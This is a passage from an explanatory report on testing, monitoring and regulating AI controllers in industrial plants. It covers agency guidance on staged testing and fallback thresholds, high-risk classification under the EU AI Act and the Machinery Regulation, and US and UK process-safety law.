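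The agencies recommend testing in stages. Early tests run on equipment set aside for testing, and a rough simulation is enough at first because developers can repeat it quickly. Later tests use more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, where the controller sends commands to real control devices while a simulator supplies the readings. The controller should enter the plant only after these tests, for further testing. Hardware in the loop can expose late or lost commands, like those that left valves in the wrong position in the Madrid house, but not errors in the simulator's model of the plant, because the readings come from that model.

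Operators should log the inputs, outputs and times of each AI decision under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. An investigator can then tell whether the controller or a person moved a valve.

Operators should also set thresholds at which control reverts to a non-AI system. CISA gives no general figures for these thresholds, but advises operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults. Suppose a program checks a controller every 15 minutes and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks. In 100 days it makes 9,600 checks and raises about 96 false alarms. If one real fault occurs, about one alarm in 97 is genuine, and a plant that reverted after every alarm would lose the controller about once a day. Waiting for two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one in 100 days, if the errors are independent. But it would delay the response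 by 15 minutes, which may be acceptable for a slowly drifting level but far too long for a runaway reaction.

The agencies are most cautious about controllers that act by themselves. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. As an example of monitoring, they describe a maintenance tool that can read plant data but can't change anything. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system lasting access to the network. Such designs suit a controller in advisory mode. A closed-loop controller has to send commands back, so it must either run inside the plant network or use a connection that attackers might exploit.

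Several systems already in use have more autonomy than this guidance recommends. The Yokkaichi controller has set its valves without approval of each step for more than four years, and software at the display factory releases about 480 decisions a day. The guidance recommends limiting such control but does not prohibit it. ENEOS had also taken many of the other precautions years before the agencies recommended them, including staged testing, independent alarms and a way to return to manual control.

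The Yokkaichi record is good evidence that closed-loop control can work on one slow process with strong protection around it. It doesn't show that the agencies are too cautious, because they are also concerned with deliberate attacks, and a controller that has run for years without trouble can still act dangerously if somebody falsifies its sensor data.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

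The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The heaviest apply to high-risk systems, and many of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system can now become high-risk by two routes with different starting dates. For stand-alone systems with uses listed in the Act, including safety components of critical infrastructure, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products, they apply from 2 August 2028. This second route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

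A firm that builds its own controller still has these duties. Under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a firm that develops a system is a provider whether it sells the system or puts it into service for its own use.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining, so a firm that retrains its network every few weeks can't be sure of keeping it. The Act is clearer about systems that have already been assessed. A change counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A firm that expects to retrain should therefore describe the retraining, and the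 tests each new version must pass, in its first assessment.

### The legal meaning of "safety component"

Both routes depend heavily on the term "safety component". Under the amended Act, a component qualifies if it meets either of two tests:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

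The Omnibus added that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control do not qualify. It made an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which qualify even if their developers only wanted to save money.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the second test with software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although the software has no safety purpose, it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only plans heating times is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission issued the draft in May, before the Omnibus changed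 the definition, but the wording of this failure test has stayed the same.

According to the draft, a theoretical possibility of danger is not enough, and purely financial loss does not count as danger. The condition about the appliance's design suggests that independent protection may matter. If a separate device reliably cut off the gas before carbon monoxide could build up, a manufacturer could argue that a software fault endangers nobody. The draft does not specify how reliable the device must be, so the manufacturer would need the kind of failure-rate evidence that functional safety standards require.

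The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention petrol depots like Buncefield. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as covering only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which would exclude a program that schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity. The exception added in July makes that reading less certain, because the guidelines might now cover the program if a fault in it could leave a hospital without water.

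### A dispatcher, an ordering system and an emergency stop

| System | Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Could its failure endanger people? | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace dispatcher | No | Normally not | Not high-risk |
| Ordering system for the 100-tonne hazardous store | No, apart from the filter that enforces the cap | Yes, if nothing else limits the stock | Normally not high-risk, because it is not part of a regulated product |
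| Learned emergency stop | Yes | Yes | High-risk if the product needs outside assessment |

The furnace dispatcher optimises performance, and its usual failures are late or spoiled lots. Spoiled wafers probably count as financial losses that involve no safety hazard, which the draft excludes, although the definition mentions property and the European Commission counts damage to property as harm. The dispatcher could meet the definition if it also chose process gases and a wrong choice could start a fire. Even then, it would be high-risk only if it were part of a product that needs outside assessment, and software that schedules a whole factory usually isn't.

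The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply to the ordering system, because a purchasing system is not normally a component of a machine or a pressure vessel, and a chemical store is not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The filter exists to prevent orders that overfill the store, which could endanger people. Such a mistake could be much more dangerous than one by the furnace dispatcher. The site still has legal duties, because the EU's Seveso III Directive regulates large stores of dangerous substances whether a person or a program places the orders.

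The emergency stop has a safety purpose. The European Commission gives similar examples, including a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell and a system that predicts runaway pressure and shuts the equipment down. Pressure equipment remains directly under the AI Act, but the Omnibus moved the AI requirements for machinery, such as the robot, to a separate law.

### The Machinery Regulation

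That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. Intertek, a certification company, stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the law's starting date is still 20 January 2027.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component must be designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, a supplier must sell it separately, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. Software that only optimises a machine can't meet this definition, however dangerous its failure would be. It could still be a safety component under the AI Act, so a manufacturer has to check both definitions.

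The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that need outside assessment. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Another covers machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers in these categories can't certify themselves, even if they follow a recognised standard. Article 25 lets them choose among three types of assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to do this work. The notified body can examine the design and leave the manufacturer to check production against it, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify each machine individually.

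The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" (Intertek, 2025). The term clearly covers a stop system that keeps learning in the factory, but it may or may not cover a network whose weights stay fixed after training, as they do in most industrial networks. A passage quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions requires the risk assessment to include hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during the machine's life. This wording fits continued learning better than fixed weights. But a manufacturer that assumes the term excludes fixed networks takes a risk, because an authority that disagreed could treat the machine as lacking a compulsory assessment.

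Annex III of the Regulation adds design requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The machines must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

### The dispute over machinery

Before the Omnibus, the AI Act's duties would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union now requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a summary for the Northern Ireland Assembly, they must reflect, among other things, risk management, data governance, documentation, quality management, monitoring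 after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network failed. Ståhl and Romani argue that workers' safeguards are unsettled until the Commission acts, and that nobody knows how completely it will transfer them. In the meantime, manufacturers may use AI Act standards to demonstrate compliance with the machinery rules, but the unions object that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

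Manufacturers wanted to avoid meeting two sets of rules for one machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the duplication as one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's trade association, estimates the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year.

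This argument is weaker than it looks. For products directly under the AI Act, the AI requirements are already part of the assessment that product law requires, and manufacturers can add AI risks to their existing risk and quality systems. Some duplicate paperwork would probably have remained, but the €600,000 figure is an upper estimate from a group that campaigned for the change. National governments also seem to have had doubts about a broader exemption. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded no support among them for Parliament's proposal to move all the product laws in the same way.

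If the Commission meets its deadline, the transfer itself will not create the gap the unions describe, because under the postponed timetable the AI Act's duties for machinery would not have started before 2 August 2028 anyway. The gap comes from the postponement, since the last of the Act's rules had been due to apply by August 2027. Workers will still have some protection in the meantime, because the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027. If the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, the duty to record its decisions also applies from then.

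The unions have a stronger point about what happens if the Commission is late or writes weak rules. The AI Act's detailed duties no longer cover machinery directly, so they would not automatically apply at the deadline. National governments can still set rules to protect workers who install or use machines, but they can't require changes to a machine that conflict with the Regulation. A country could require training for forklift drivers, for example, but probably couldn't require manufacturers to add a recorder. Factories that buy such equipment before 2028 can ask for test results and decision logs in the purchase contract.

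### Process-safety law in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard covers sites with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. For flammable gases, the threshold is generally 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) in one location. The standard requires employers to write a hazard analysis that includes the consequences of failed controls, and to review it at least every five years.

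The standard also requires a procedure for managing change. Before changing technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must record the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and train the workers it affects. Transferring control of two valves from operators to a learned controller would almost certainly count as such a change. Whether retraining the controller counts is less clear. The procedure does not apply to a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. A learned network has no detailed specification, so it is safer to treat each new version as a change.

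Britain's COMAH regulations apply to sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of the largest sites must send regulators a safety report showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and taken the necessary measures to prevent them. They must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if a change could significantly affect the hazards.

Neither law sets a target for how often a learned controller may fail. Both require evidence about hazards, protective equipment and the effects of changes. A calculation like the one for the tank's shutdown would be useful as evidence, but a simulated gain in output would not.

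A firm's duties under both laws also depend on how much of a substance it holds, so an ordering policy could change them. Suppose a US site usually holds 4 tonnes of a flammable gas, and a learned policy raises that to 5 because ordering in bulk is cheaper. The site would then cross the federal threshold and need a hazard analysis and a change procedure. To stay below the threshold, a firm has to give the ordering system a hard cap on the total amount on site and in transit.
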